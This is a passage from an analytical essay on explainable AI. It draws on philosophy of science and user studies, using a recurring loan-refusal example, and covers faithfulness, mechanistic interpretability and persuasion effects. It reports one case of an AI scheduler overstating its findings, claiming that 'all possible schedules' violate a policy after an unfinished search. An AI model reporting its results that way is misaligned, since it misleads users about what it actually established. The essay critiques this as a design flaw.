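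3. **Give causes, not bare probabilities.** A statistic doesn't satisfy someone who asks why, unless the system also says what lies behind it.
4. **Treat explaining as a conversation.** The system should fit its answer to what the user already believes, and let the user ask more.

Miller says that truth and likelihood do matter, although his heading for the third finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", could suggest otherwise. Suppose again that, at every level of debt, one applicant in ten earns 60,000 euros and the rest earn 40,000. The lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that it turns down 90 percent of the people who owe as much as she does, but she still wouldn't know how her debt affects her score.

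To illustrate the fourth rule, Miller continues the dialogue about the program that sorts pictures of spiders and beetles. The program tells the user that the animal in the picture has eight legs, and the user asks how it got that number. The program highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the program answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". To take part in such an exchange, the program has to keep a record of what it has already told the user.

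A lender that followed all four rules might write: "We refused your application because you owe 15,000 euros. Most people with your income who apply to us owe about 5,000." If the applicant asked whether a better-paid job would have helped, the lender would answer that an income of 50,000 euros would have been enough, without repeating the point about her debt. She would see the formula only if she asked for it, whereas a lender following Hempel or Woodward would have sent it first.

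Miller's rules don't justify the lender in citing the missed payment. He describes explainable AI as revealing the underlying causes of a decision, and he separates finding those causes from choosing which to mention. His rules are mostly about the choice, so a designer could follow them in form while citing false causes, and the letter would read just as well.

### How a true answer can fail

People interpret an explanation using whatever else they know, so even a true one can fail to convince them. The psychologist Ruth Byrne found in 1989 that people stop drawing obvious conclusions once they think of a further condition. If lightning storms cause forest fires and there was a storm, most people conclude that there was a fire. Far fewer do if they have also heard that fires need dry leaves. The applicant who reads "because you owe 15,000 euros" may remember a colleague who owes the same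 amount and got the loan. If she doesn't know that the colleague earns 60,000, she may decide that the letter is untrue. The lender could prevent this by writing "because you owe 15,000 euros on an income of 40,000", which is slightly longer but harder to refute with a counterexample.

People also tend to discount one cause when they know of another. Someone who sees a wet lawn may credit the new sprinkler, then drop that idea on hearing that it rained, although both could have wet the grass. The applicant knows that she missed a payment last spring, so she may give her debt too little weight, even if the letter mentions only the debt. A careful lender would add that its model doesn't use payment history. People don't usually mention things that had no effect, but here the applicant already suspects one of them.

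### Asking a scheduler why

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) took their design principles from Miller and applied them to a program that schedules nurses' shifts. The program has twenty policies, including one that forbids understaffing a shift and others that record particular nurses' preferences. Each policy it breaks adds penalty points, and it searches for a schedule that avoids them.

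Suppose that a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday, February 3 off. The program then does the following:

1. It adds a temporary rule that Zelda may not have that day off.
2. It computes the schedule again.
3. It checks which policies the new schedule breaks.
4. It reports those policies as the reason for the original decision.

In this case, it reports that Zelda's first weekly day off has to be a Saturday. The answer is contrastive and leaves out the policies that made no difference. It also comes from running the scheduler itself, so there is no obvious way for it to give a reason that is merely plausible.

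Even so, one of the explanations overstates what the program found. A user asks why another nurse, Howard, does not have the day shift on February 8. With Howard on that shift, the search for the best schedule doesn't finish in a reasonable time, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the latest schedule it has found. In that schedule, a nurse called Yanni loses her preferred shift. The program then writes that "all possible schedules" would violate some policy, and notes that other schedules might violate different policies. But an unfinished search can't establish that every schedule would violate a policy.

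Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said that each made sense straight away, and five wanted more information about Howard's. The sample is tiny, and asking readers whether a text makes sense wouldn't reveal that it overstates what the program found.

### Cars that seem to want something

Miller also expected people to want machines explained in the terms they use for human behaviour. For intentional acts, these are mostly reasons. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation for self-driving cars in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*.

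They made 14 short animated videos of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car turns right past a building and stops for pedestrians. In the first part of the study, 54 people each watched seven videos and responded to four prompts about the blue car:

- *Descriptive:* describe what it did.
- *Teleological* (citing a purpose): explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal.
- *Mechanistic:* explain how the situation influenced it to take these actions.
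- *Counterfactual:* describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

In the second part, 382 other people rated 986 of these texts, none of them descriptive. Each person rated 13 explanations of one video on five-point scales. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a single quality score.

Mechanistic and teleological prompts led to better-rated explanations than the counterfactual prompt, but the estimated effects on quality were small, at 0.10 and 0.09. The effects on trust were smaller, at 0.04 each, and the one for teleological prompts was not clearly different from zero. What raters saw in a text mattered more. The more they thought it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality and the more they thought it helped them judge when to trust the car. Their view of how much a text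 concerned these purposes predicted both ratings better than the number of causes or how much the text mentioned other road users or the road layout. People also mentioned purposes without being asked. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to".

In earlier experiments, people had preferred counterfactual explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues describe one by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, in which a program judged whether somebody had drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied to read that the person would have been under the limit after three units than to read that five units had put the person over it. In a related study by Greta Warren and colleagues, people again preferred the counterfactuals, although causal explanations helped them just as much to predict the program's decisions.

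Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people treat a car in traffic as an agent, but not a simple calculation. The wording of the prompts could also explain some of the difference. The counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene, not for an explanation, and one participant replied that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. That is a poor answer to why the car stopped, and raters gave it 2.13 out of 5. The study is therefore weak evidence against a well-chosen counterfactual such as "with a debt of 10,000 you would have been approved".

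The link between purpose and quality is also a correlation, and the same people gave both ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything. Half of the writers in the first part believed that the blue car was self-driving, while the others read only that it was a car, and this made no difference to the ratings of their explanations. But every rater saw it called a self-driving car in the questions about quality and trust, so the study can't show that people judge explanations of human drivers in the same way.

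### If the car has no purposes

Suppose people do prefer the explanation "it stopped to protect the pedestrians", and the car doesn't want anything. Whether a designer may use that explanation depends on how the car works.

Some driving programs compare possible manoeuvres by how well each one serves a stored goal. The goal is then a cause of what the car does, because the car would drive differently if an engineer changed its destination or the penalty for a collision. On Woodward's interventionist account, citing the goal can therefore explain the car's behaviour without assuming that the car has desires. Gyevnar and colleagues see people's preference for explanations that cite purposes as a reason to build such cars, since the cars' decisions are easier to explain in that way.

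A different car might have learned to copy the steering and braking of human drivers. It would have no stored goal for an engineer to change. The drivers it copied, and probably its manufacturer, wanted to keep pedestrians safe, but that purpose played no part in the car's computation. Its designer could honestly write, "We trained this car on people who stop for pedestrians."

It matters whose purpose an explanation cites. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that, after an accident, a company could describe the car as if it had made up its own mind, to draw attention away from its designers. They also think a refused loan applicant may reasonably want to hear about the bank's financial goals as well as the numbers in its model. A lender that writes "we set up this model to limit our losses" tells her a real purpose and whose it is, unlike one that writes "the model wanted to protect you from debt".

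Gyevnar and colleagues measured only people's opinions of the explanations. They point out that it is not yet known whether citing purposes helps anyone predict what a car will do.

### What readers fill in

A reader who takes a car for an agent may infer more about it than anybody told her. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* analyses this with the *folk concepts* that people use to make sense of behaviour. Its example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera makes the software take a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. The car drives at 50, hits a bump that it had not detected, and leaves the road. Someone who understands the crash will have a place for each of these:

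- *representation causes*, which affected how the car represented its surroundings (the sign and the debris);
- the *internal representation* itself (a limit of 50);
- *external causes*, which affected the outcome but not the representation (the bump);
- *contrast cases*, such as what would have happened with a clean camera.

If an explanation leaves one of these out, readers tend to supply it themselves, and they may get it wrong. Common methods of explaining AI all leave something out:

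| Method | What it might show the reader | What the reader may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Mexican" was the important word in "Best Mexican I've ever had!" | The program treats the word as a nationality, when it treats it as a type of food |
| Influential training example | A picture of a tiger led the program to label a cat a carnivore | The stripes mattered, when something else did |
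| Concept attribution | The program detected "whiskers" in a picture of a cat | It responded to the cat's whiskers, when it responded to blades of grass |

This can have serious consequences for the refused loan applicant. If the lender sends her the model's feature attributions (0 for income and −20 for debt) without mentioning that they compare her with a typical applicant, she may conclude that income doesn't count. She might then turn down a job that pays 50,000, although that income would have got her the loan.

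The readers in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* are invented, so the analysis predicts mistakes without measuring how often people make them. The paper does cite an experiment by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, in which computer science students and people without that training both attributed human-like minds to AI systems. The effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language, which is also the most natural form for an explanation that follows Miller's rules.

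The paper recommends giving readers all the missing parts and letting them test their ideas by questioning the system. It counts an explanation as successful if the reader has a *coherent* picture, one that further observations of the system don't contradict. Faithfulness helps with this, but the paper doesn't require it. This standard works best for people who can observe the system a lot. If the applicant could enter a clean payment record and see the model refuse her again, she would have to give up the story about the missed payment. With only a letter, she may never see anything that contradicts that story, so her picture could stay coherent even if it were wrong.

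### Persuaded when the system is wrong

The main objection to building systems that explain as people do is that the systems may become more convincing without becoming more informative. Designers who keep whichever explanations users rate highest may end up with letters about missed payments.

Several recent experiments support part of this worry. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied how 308 people used a language model's answers to objective questions. People relied more on both right and wrong answers when the model explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. Training the model to explain more smoothly could therefore remove inconsistencies that help users notice mistakes.

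*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent of the time with them. That difference was not significant, but the estimate is imprecise enough that explanations could have cut the odds of an override by almost a third. The paper also cautions that the result doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People who simply accept more advice will do better overall if most of it is correct.

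Such effects may occur because people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with this result, and a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasons from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, and the comment suggests that people checked the evidence because they distrusted the system, rather than that explanations discouraged them from checking.

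Letting people talk with the system may not protect them either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on advice given in conversation. When participants didn't find out the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims had an advantage only in interactive conversations with participants who were already confident of the true answer. The experiments tested general advice, not explanations, but the refused applicant is in a similar position because she doesn't know how the model works and nobody will tell her whether the letter was accurate.

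The content of an explanation can still make a difference. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI system, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased "appropriate switching" (roughly, changing an answer when one should) by 12 percent. The paper also cites earlier work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations that reveal where an AI system might fail improve people's decisions about when to rely on it.

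These experiments show that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, but not that Miller's rules make this worse, because none of them compared an explanation that follows the rules with one that breaks them. The rules plausibly do make it worse sometimes, since a single cause stated confidently leaves a reader little to check. His rule about probabilities needn't add to the problem, because it concerns statistics offered as an answer to "why?". A system that cites a cause can still report how uncertain its result is.

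### Selecting from true causes only

Miller's defenders can reply that human habits of selection are harmless if the system has only true causes to select from. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, take a position that fits this reply. They define an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a particular group of people understand something. Like Miller, they regard explaining as a social process, in which information may have to pass back and forth several times. But they would not count the letter about the missed payment as an explanation, even if it satisfied the person who received it.

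The lender could apply this idea in two steps. It first changes each candidate cause in the model, one at a time, and checks whether the refusal stands. Lower debt or higher income can overturn it, but a clean payment record can't. The lender then chooses between debt and income as a person would, preferring the more unusual cause, and probably cites the debt. Because this preference only ranks true answers, it can't introduce a false one.

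This reply seems right but incomplete, and the nurse scheduler shows that designers can build something close to what it describes. The reply is much harder to apply to a model with a billion adjustable numbers, where nobody can simply list the causes. Leue and colleagues ask designers to deduce explanations from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, but concede that any model of the surroundings will be idealized.

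Choosing among true causes can also serve the lender more than the applicant. Suppose customers accept a refusal more calmly when told about their debts than about their wages. The lender could then cite debt every time both causes passed the first step, and never write a false sentence. Since readers fill in what a letter leaves out, the lender would have to check what people conclude from the letter as well as whether its sentences are true. It could, for instance, ask the applicant whether her neighbour, with the same debt and an income of 60,000, would get the loan.

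Finally, a decision may be wrong even if the explanation of it is faithful. The people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had to judge whether an answer was correct, and they might not have been able to tell even if they had known exactly how the model reached it. But a faithful explanation sometimes reveals a mistake. If the applicant owes 5,000 euros but a clerk typed 15 instead of 5, she can spot the error as soon as she reads "because you owe 15,000 euros". She would have no reason to ask what figure the clerk entered if the letter mentioned the missed payment instead.

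## What happens when a system is built to meet a philosophical standard?

A designer who follows Miller's rules still has to find the causes to choose from. Another designer might start with that problem, taking a definition of explanation from the philosophy of science and accepting only methods that meet it. Woodward's interventionist account suits this well, because engineers can change a program's inputs and rerun it as often as they like.

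### From a definition to a test

Suppose a system b receives an input x and gives the output b(x). On an interventionist specification, an explanation of that output is a rule G that meets two conditions:

1. For the actual input, G gives the system's output: G(x) = b(x), within an agreed margin of error.
2. For at least one other input x′, the system's output is different and G gives that output too: G(x′) = b(x′).

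Without condition 2, the lender could explain the refusal by saying that its model refuses every cat owner with her income and debt. That rule is accurate, but it covers no case with a different result. The lender's formula meets both conditions because it gives the right result for every applicant. Methods for explaining more complicated systems often do less well.

A counterfactual explanation such as "at 10 you would have been approved" describes one case with a different result but gives no rule. People usually supply the rule themselves, and they may pick a wrong one or find none. Hendrycks and colleagues published a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a program had labelled "banana". The program labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "With a red shovel it would not have been a banana" is true but baffling until somebody suggests that the program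 may mistake mostly yellow pictures for bananas.

Feature attributions show which inputs mattered, compared with a reference case, but not how the output depends on them. The applicant's attributions are 0 for income and −20 for debt. To work out from these that each extra thousand of debt lowers her score by two points, she would also need to know that the model is linear and that a typical applicant owes five thousand.

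Even together, these two kinds of explanation can leave the rule open. Suppose a rival lender computes income − 10, takes off another 20 points from anyone who owes more than 10, and also approves people who score 20 or more. The typical applicant scores 30 with both lenders and ours scores 10, so her attributions are the same. Both lenders can also truthfully tell her that she would have been approved with a debt of 10. But they treat other changes differently:

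| Income | Debt | Our lender | Rival lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 10, refused | 10, refused |
| 40 | 10 | 20, approved | 30, approved |
| 44 | 12 | 20, approved | 14, refused |

Attributions therefore fail the interventionist test for an explanation, but they are evidence for one and can still be very useful. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected a label, may show that a program for spotting tanks responds mainly to the sky. Engineers then know that something is wrong, even if they don't yet know how the sky affects the label.

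A *surrogate* is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. It can pass the test, because it is a rule and usually covers cases with different results. How good it is depends on which cases it gets wrong. Suppose again that one applicant in ten owes 15 instead of 5 and, independently, one in ten earns 60 instead of 40. The surrogate "refuse anyone who owes more than 10" is then right about 99 percent of applicants and wrong only about those who owe 15 and earn 60. But the refused applicant would conclude from it that a better-paid job can't help her, although an income of 50 would get her the loan. For her, the surrogate's accuracy about the changes she could make matters more than its accuracy about other applicants.

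Some evidence suggests that people need rules. In a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, a program advised people on insulin doses. Participants who saw two contrasting cases for each decision were no better than those who got no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the program's advice. Participants who saw rules, such as that the program would have advised a normal dose after one unit of alcohol or less, were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. This only partly supports the interventionist standard, which values rules largely because they let people work out what would happen in other cases. The rules may not have improved prediction because each covered a single decision.

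### Choosing among rules that pass

Many rules may pass the test for the same output. Under Woodward's idea of explanatory depth, a rule is better if it lets us answer more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. A designer can therefore look for rules that are more accurate, cover a broader range of cases or use more abstract variables.

Abstract variables help because they cover more cases. "These pixels are yellow" describes the dragonfly picture, but "the picture is mostly yellow" also lets us predict what happens when the yellow is somewhere else. Franklin-Hall's objection to Woodward shows that abstraction can go too far. Suppose the pigeon that pecks at red targets also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its brain. "Because it received one of these four stimuli" is more abstract than "because the target was red" and covers every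 peck, but it's a worse explanation. The philosopher Thomas Blanchard suggests, roughly, leaving out alternatives that make no difference in the case at hand. When the target is red, the pigeon will peck with or without food. By the same reasoning, "your score was below 20" is a poor explanation for the applicant, although it is true of everyone the lender refuses.

Breadth is less straightforward. One image classifier recognized a fish called the tench by the fingers around it, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. An explanation that cites this pattern in the training pictures also applies to many other systems that have learned an irrelevant feature from their data. It is deeper not simply because it applies to more systems, but because engineers can also use it to work out how this classifier would have behaved if trained on tench without hands, and so how to repair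 it.

### True of the model, false of the world

The causes in this specification are the system's inputs, which need not cause anything in the world that the system describes. For example, a flagpole's height helps explain the length of its shadow, but a program might estimate the height from the shadow. The shadow's length then explains the program's estimate, since a different length would have changed it, but it doesn't explain the height of the pole.

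A counterfactual can therefore be true of the lender's model and still disappoint the applicant. The lender tells her, correctly, that with an income of 50 and the same debt she would have been approved. She takes a job that pays 50, but needs a car to get there and borrows 6 to buy it. Her debt is now 21 and her score is 50 − 42 = 8, lower than before. The lender had assumed a higher income with the same debt, but she could not raise her income without borrowing.

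Or suppose her brother takes over 5 of her debt on paper, but she keeps paying him every month. The model now approves her, as the counterfactual predicted. She is no better able to repay the loan, though, so she would be wrong to take the approval as a sign that she can afford it.

This matters even more in medicine. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) gives the example of a system that associates asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively. The statement "With asthma, this patient's predicted risk would have been lower" may be true of the system, but asthma doesn't protect anyone. A hospital that relied on the association and treated asthmatics less urgently would take away the care that had helped them.

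In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) turn the philosophical literature into design principles for medical AI. One principle is that explanations must support intervention, so designers should check whether an explanation tracks real dependencies in the interventionist sense. They criticize a breast-cancer classifier that explains itself with heatmaps, because a doctor learns at best that a highlighted region is correlated with the output. They prefer a pneumonia detector that explains itself by altering a patient's chest X-ray just enough to change the diagnosis.

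The altered X-ray answers a what-if question about the detector, and a doctor can see whether the detector responds to signs that she would also look for. But editing the picture changes the detector's diagnosis without changing the patient's lungs, so the doctor needs other evidence to choose a treatment.

Whether medical AI needs causal explanations is disputed. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Alex John London holds that accuracy should come first, because medicine often succeeds without a robust causal model of why a treatment works. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig reply that explanations in medicine should be testable and tied to causal hypotheses. The asthma example suggests that the need for a causal explanation depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. Accuracy in past cases may be enough to estimate how many beds to keep free, but not to decide to change the treatment on which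 that accuracy depended.

### Checking the steps in between

A rule that matches a system's outputs may still reach them by different steps. A stricter standard requires the steps to match too, much as the new mechanists in philosophy want to know which parts produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to meet this standard for neural networks. These consist of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which turns numbers from earlier layers into a new number called its activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how trained networks work by uncovering their mechanisms, and argues that the field needs philosophers to help clarify its concepts and explanatory strategies.

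Researchers typically look for the components behind a behaviour and hypothesise what they compute. They then change the activations and check that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such checks single out one explanation. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The six neurons form only 63 possible groups, so the researchers could examine all of them, which is impossible in a large network.

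One strategy is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour without the rest. Researchers measure how well it does so by

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree)

XOR has four possible inputs, so a circuit that agrees with the network on three of them has an error of 0.25. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits with an error of 0. For each circuit, they also found several consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed.

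The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For example, one can compute XOR by checking whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then answering 1 only if OR is 1 and AND is 0. For the inputs 1 and 0, OR is 1, AND is 0 and the answer is 1. If we change AND to 1, its value for the inputs 1 and 1, the answer becomes 0. To test whether certain neurons compute AND, researchers run the network on 1 and 1, copy the activations of those neurons into a run on 1 and 0, and see whether the output also becomes 0. The *intervention interchange accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's, and a perfect score is 1.

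But one can also compute XOR with different intermediate steps, by checking for "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and answering 1 if either is true. Méloux and colleagues tried just two candidate algorithms on their network and found that each scored a perfect 1 in several places.

The network is tiny, so this doesn't show how often the problem occurs in large models. A task with only four inputs allows few tests, and a richer task might eliminate more candidates. But a larger network also has more places to find a candidate algorithm, too many for researchers to check. The result does show that passing these tests perfectly doesn't prove an explanation is the only one.

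Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. One program might calculate the applicant's score by doubling her debt and subtracting the result from her income, and another by subtracting her debt from her income twice. She has no reason to care which one the lender uses, because they give everybody the same score. An engineer who wants debt to count three times does care, because only the first program contains a 2 that can be changed to a 3. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar pragmatic option, requiring only that an explanation allow prediction or control. Those who think there must be a single explanation would need stricter tests.

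Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that mechanistic explanations must be about the model itself, describe real structures in it, trace causes and be open to refutation. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the activations it implies closely match the model's own at every layer. They argue that there is a single ideal explanation, the computation that the model carries out on what it has learned to represent.

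The XOR result doesn't strictly contradict them. There could be one correct explanation that the usual tests fail to identify, and matching activations at every layer is a more demanding test than matching outputs after a swap. But if two algorithms both predict the effect of every intervention anyone can make, it is hard to see what further fact would make only one of them the model's algorithm. An interventionist, in particular, would have little reason to believe in such a fact.

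### Different norms for different purposes

Perhaps a designer shouldn't look for a single standard. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation by what people want to change or decide, and gives each its own criteria. The last column applies them to the loan.

| Type | What it provides | Where one would intervene | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
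| Diagnostic | What in the model led to this output | The trained model | Her debt took 20 points off a typical score |
| Expectation | How the model behaves in general | The model's design | More debt never raises a score |
| Explication | An account that its audience understands | The presentation | A clear letter |
| Role | Whether the model should have this job | Procedures and regulation | Who reviews refusals, and why the lender may use a model at all |

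Yao counts saliency maps and feature attributions as diagnostic, along with LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate to a model's behaviour near one input. The apparent conflict with the interventionist test, which attributions fail, is small in practice because Yao recommends calling such tools "AI Model Diagnostics" to avoid giving them too much authority. He compares them with an aeroplane's flight recorder. Investigators need the recording, but a full account of a crash may also have to cover the pilots, the maintenance crew and the rules they worked under.

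A lender could use pluralism as an excuse, claiming that a letter which failed one standard was meant to meet another. Yao partly prevents this by making some types of explanation depend on others. A letter that the applicant understands must also rest on an accurate diagnosis, so a letter citing the missed payment fails however clearly it is written. But a lender could still give a perfect diagnosis to an applicant who wanted to know whether a model should be making the decision, so pluralism helps only if someone first finds out what the applicant is asking.

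### When nobody knows the right answer

The lender can check any explanation against its formula, but for most neural networks nobody has a correct explanation to check against. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) call this the ground-truth problem and propose two tests of consistency in place of that check.

*Explanation method robustness* concerns a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. If a case is an input together with its output, the first half of this requirement is

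if distance(case 1, case 2) < ε, then distance(explanation 1, explanation 2) < δ

where ε and δ are tolerances that one has to choose for the purpose. *Explanatory robustness* concerns several methods. If they have the same goal, they should agree about the same case, and they should not also agree when the cases are clearly different. Schuster and Boge would test each method separately before comparing them, because unreliable methods can agree by accident.

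Both halves of each test are necessary. A program that cited a missed payment in every letter would be stable but would give approved and refused applicants the same explanation. Real methods have failed in a similar way. Schuster and Boge cite research in which many kinds of saliency map looked very similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random settings. In other research, adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of map even though the network's prediction stayed the same. In some studies, LIME and the attribution method SHAP rarely agreed with each other.

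But two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Compared with a typical applicant, the refused applicant's income contributes 0 and her debt −20. Compared with someone who has no income and no debt, her income contributes 40 and her debt −30. Both sets of figures correctly account for her score of 10. Schuster and Boge require the methods to share a goal, and for attributions that goal must include the same reference case.

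They regard their criteria as necessary for trusting an explanation, but accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often explanations that pass both tests are right. To find out, researchers would have to apply the tests to systems whose correct explanations they already know.

### Which norm, and how much detail?

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, so a designer who adopts one account has to defend the choice, which can determine whether a system counts as explained at all. Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks already meet Hempel's standard, because one can derive any output from the network's settings and its input. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network's settings amount to a law, which Hempel's standard requires. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, every working network already has explanations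 for its outputs, even a network with a billion settings whose calculations nobody can follow. By the mechanistic standard, hardly any large network has been explained.

Designers can't avoid this problem by ignoring philosophy. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind well-known methods and found that small technical changes can reflect quite different ideas of what an explanation is. In layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation is defined as a sum of contributions from the inputs that approximates the output. Its inventors supported the method largely with pictures that looked right. Integrated Gradients explains an input only by comparison with a reference point. In both cases the inventors had to take a position on what an explanation is, whether or not they argued for it.

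Woodward defends a norm by its purpose. On that view, the applicant's wish for a different result next time is a good reason to give her an interventionist explanation, but a much weaker reason to give her a mechanistic one, which would suit the engineer better.

A correct explanation may also be too large to use. Suppose the lender printed a table with the result for every combination of whole-number income and debt from 0 to 200. It would have 201 × 201 = 40,401 rows, pass the interventionist test with perfect accuracy and answer every what-if question in that range. Yet almost anyone would prefer the formula. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, offers a possible reason in its claim that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. But compression is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier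 to understand.

For a neural network there may be no equivalent of the formula. Schuster and Boge describe a proposal by Anders Søgaard to look for the approximation with the smallest value of

mismatch with the model + *w* × size of the approximation

where *w* is the weight given to brevity. With a small *w* the result is detailed and faithful, and with a large *w* it is short and rough. Neither the formula nor any of the philosophical accounts determines *w*, which has to come from the person who will use the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make their hope for a good compromise explicit in a *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize to new cases. They accept that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if it is false.

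### Reasons of the kind people give

Zerilli thinks that many explanations of AI decisions don't need to go so deep. He argues that people who want to judge whether an automated decision was justified can often do so with the kind of explanation they would accept from a human official.

Part of his argument is that when a machine takes over a human's job, we should in the first instance hold it to the same standards. A judge explains a sentence by citing her beliefs and aims, such as thinking the offender was remorseful. We don't ask for a scan of her brain, which is at least as hard to understand as a neural network.

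Zerilli also defends such explanations on their own merits. They are brief, and good ones let us predict what the decision-maker will do in other cases. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this makes it easier to predict. We can predict a chess program's next move fairly well without reading its code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. In a program that predicts reoffending, the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalizations it learned in training take the place of beliefs, and the task of assigning a risk score takes the place of a desire.

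His best example is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the program relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. "There was snow, so I concluded it was a wolf" is the kind of reason a person might give. It is also enough for someone to reject the decision without knowing anything about the network's layers.

Zerilli recognizes exceptions. Engineers need a deeper account to repair a malfunction, and so does anyone who finds an unexpected correlation like the one between asthma and recovery, since knowing the reason isn't enough to tell whether to trust the correlation. He also limits the argument to systems trained on labelled examples, which he considers too simple to have ulterior motives. That is plausible for a risk score, but more capable systems would need a separate argument.

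The appeal to parity is the weaker part of Zerilli's case. He admits that people's stated reasons may rarely let anyone predict their choices, so an explanation could be as good as a human's and still be poor. We put up with poor explanations from people partly because we can't rerun a judge's decision with one fact changed. It seems odd to give up that check for a program, which we can rerun easily.

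His requirement of predictive accuracy also needs strengthening. He discusses a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. By the interventionist standard, that explanation is false of the model, because changing a prisoner's race and nothing else would leave the score unchanged.

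The same problem arises in the loan example. Suppose that nearly everyone the lender's model refuses because of debt has also missed a payment, and that hardly anyone else has. "You missed a payment" would be a brief and familiar reason that predicts refusals well. To exclude it, the lender must require that a reason predict the model's decision correctly even when only the cited factor changes, a test the missed payment fails. A lender that applies this test can still give reasons in ordinary language.

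## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful, convincing or both?

The lender can test its letter about the missed payment by rerunning its model with a clean payment record. It can also ask the applicant whether the letter makes sense to her. The letter fails the first test and may well pass the second, so the lender has to know which test matters to it, which depends on what it thinks an explanation is.

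Researchers often credit Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, though they took the terms from earlier writers. They complained that many tests confused the two, and they wanted to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. On their view, asking people how good an explanation is measures only its plausibility.

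In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) match existing measures with theories of explanation. Most of the measures fit either Salmon's causal theory or a theory from cognitive science in which an explanation repairs someone's mental model. Their own measure follows Achinstein, who holds that explaining means answering questions to produce understanding. Their software estimates how well a text answers basic questions about its subject, such as why, how and when. They accept that an explanation can be false, so a detailed but false letter about a missed payment, with the date and amount, might score higher than one true sentence about debt.

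### Changing the inputs

Rerunning a model with something changed is the natural test for an interventionist. Two common measures, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined for programs that classify text, start from the model's support for its output, such as the probability it gives to "refuse":

comprehensiveness = support with the full input − support with the cited parts removed

sufficiency = support with the full input − support with only the cited parts kept

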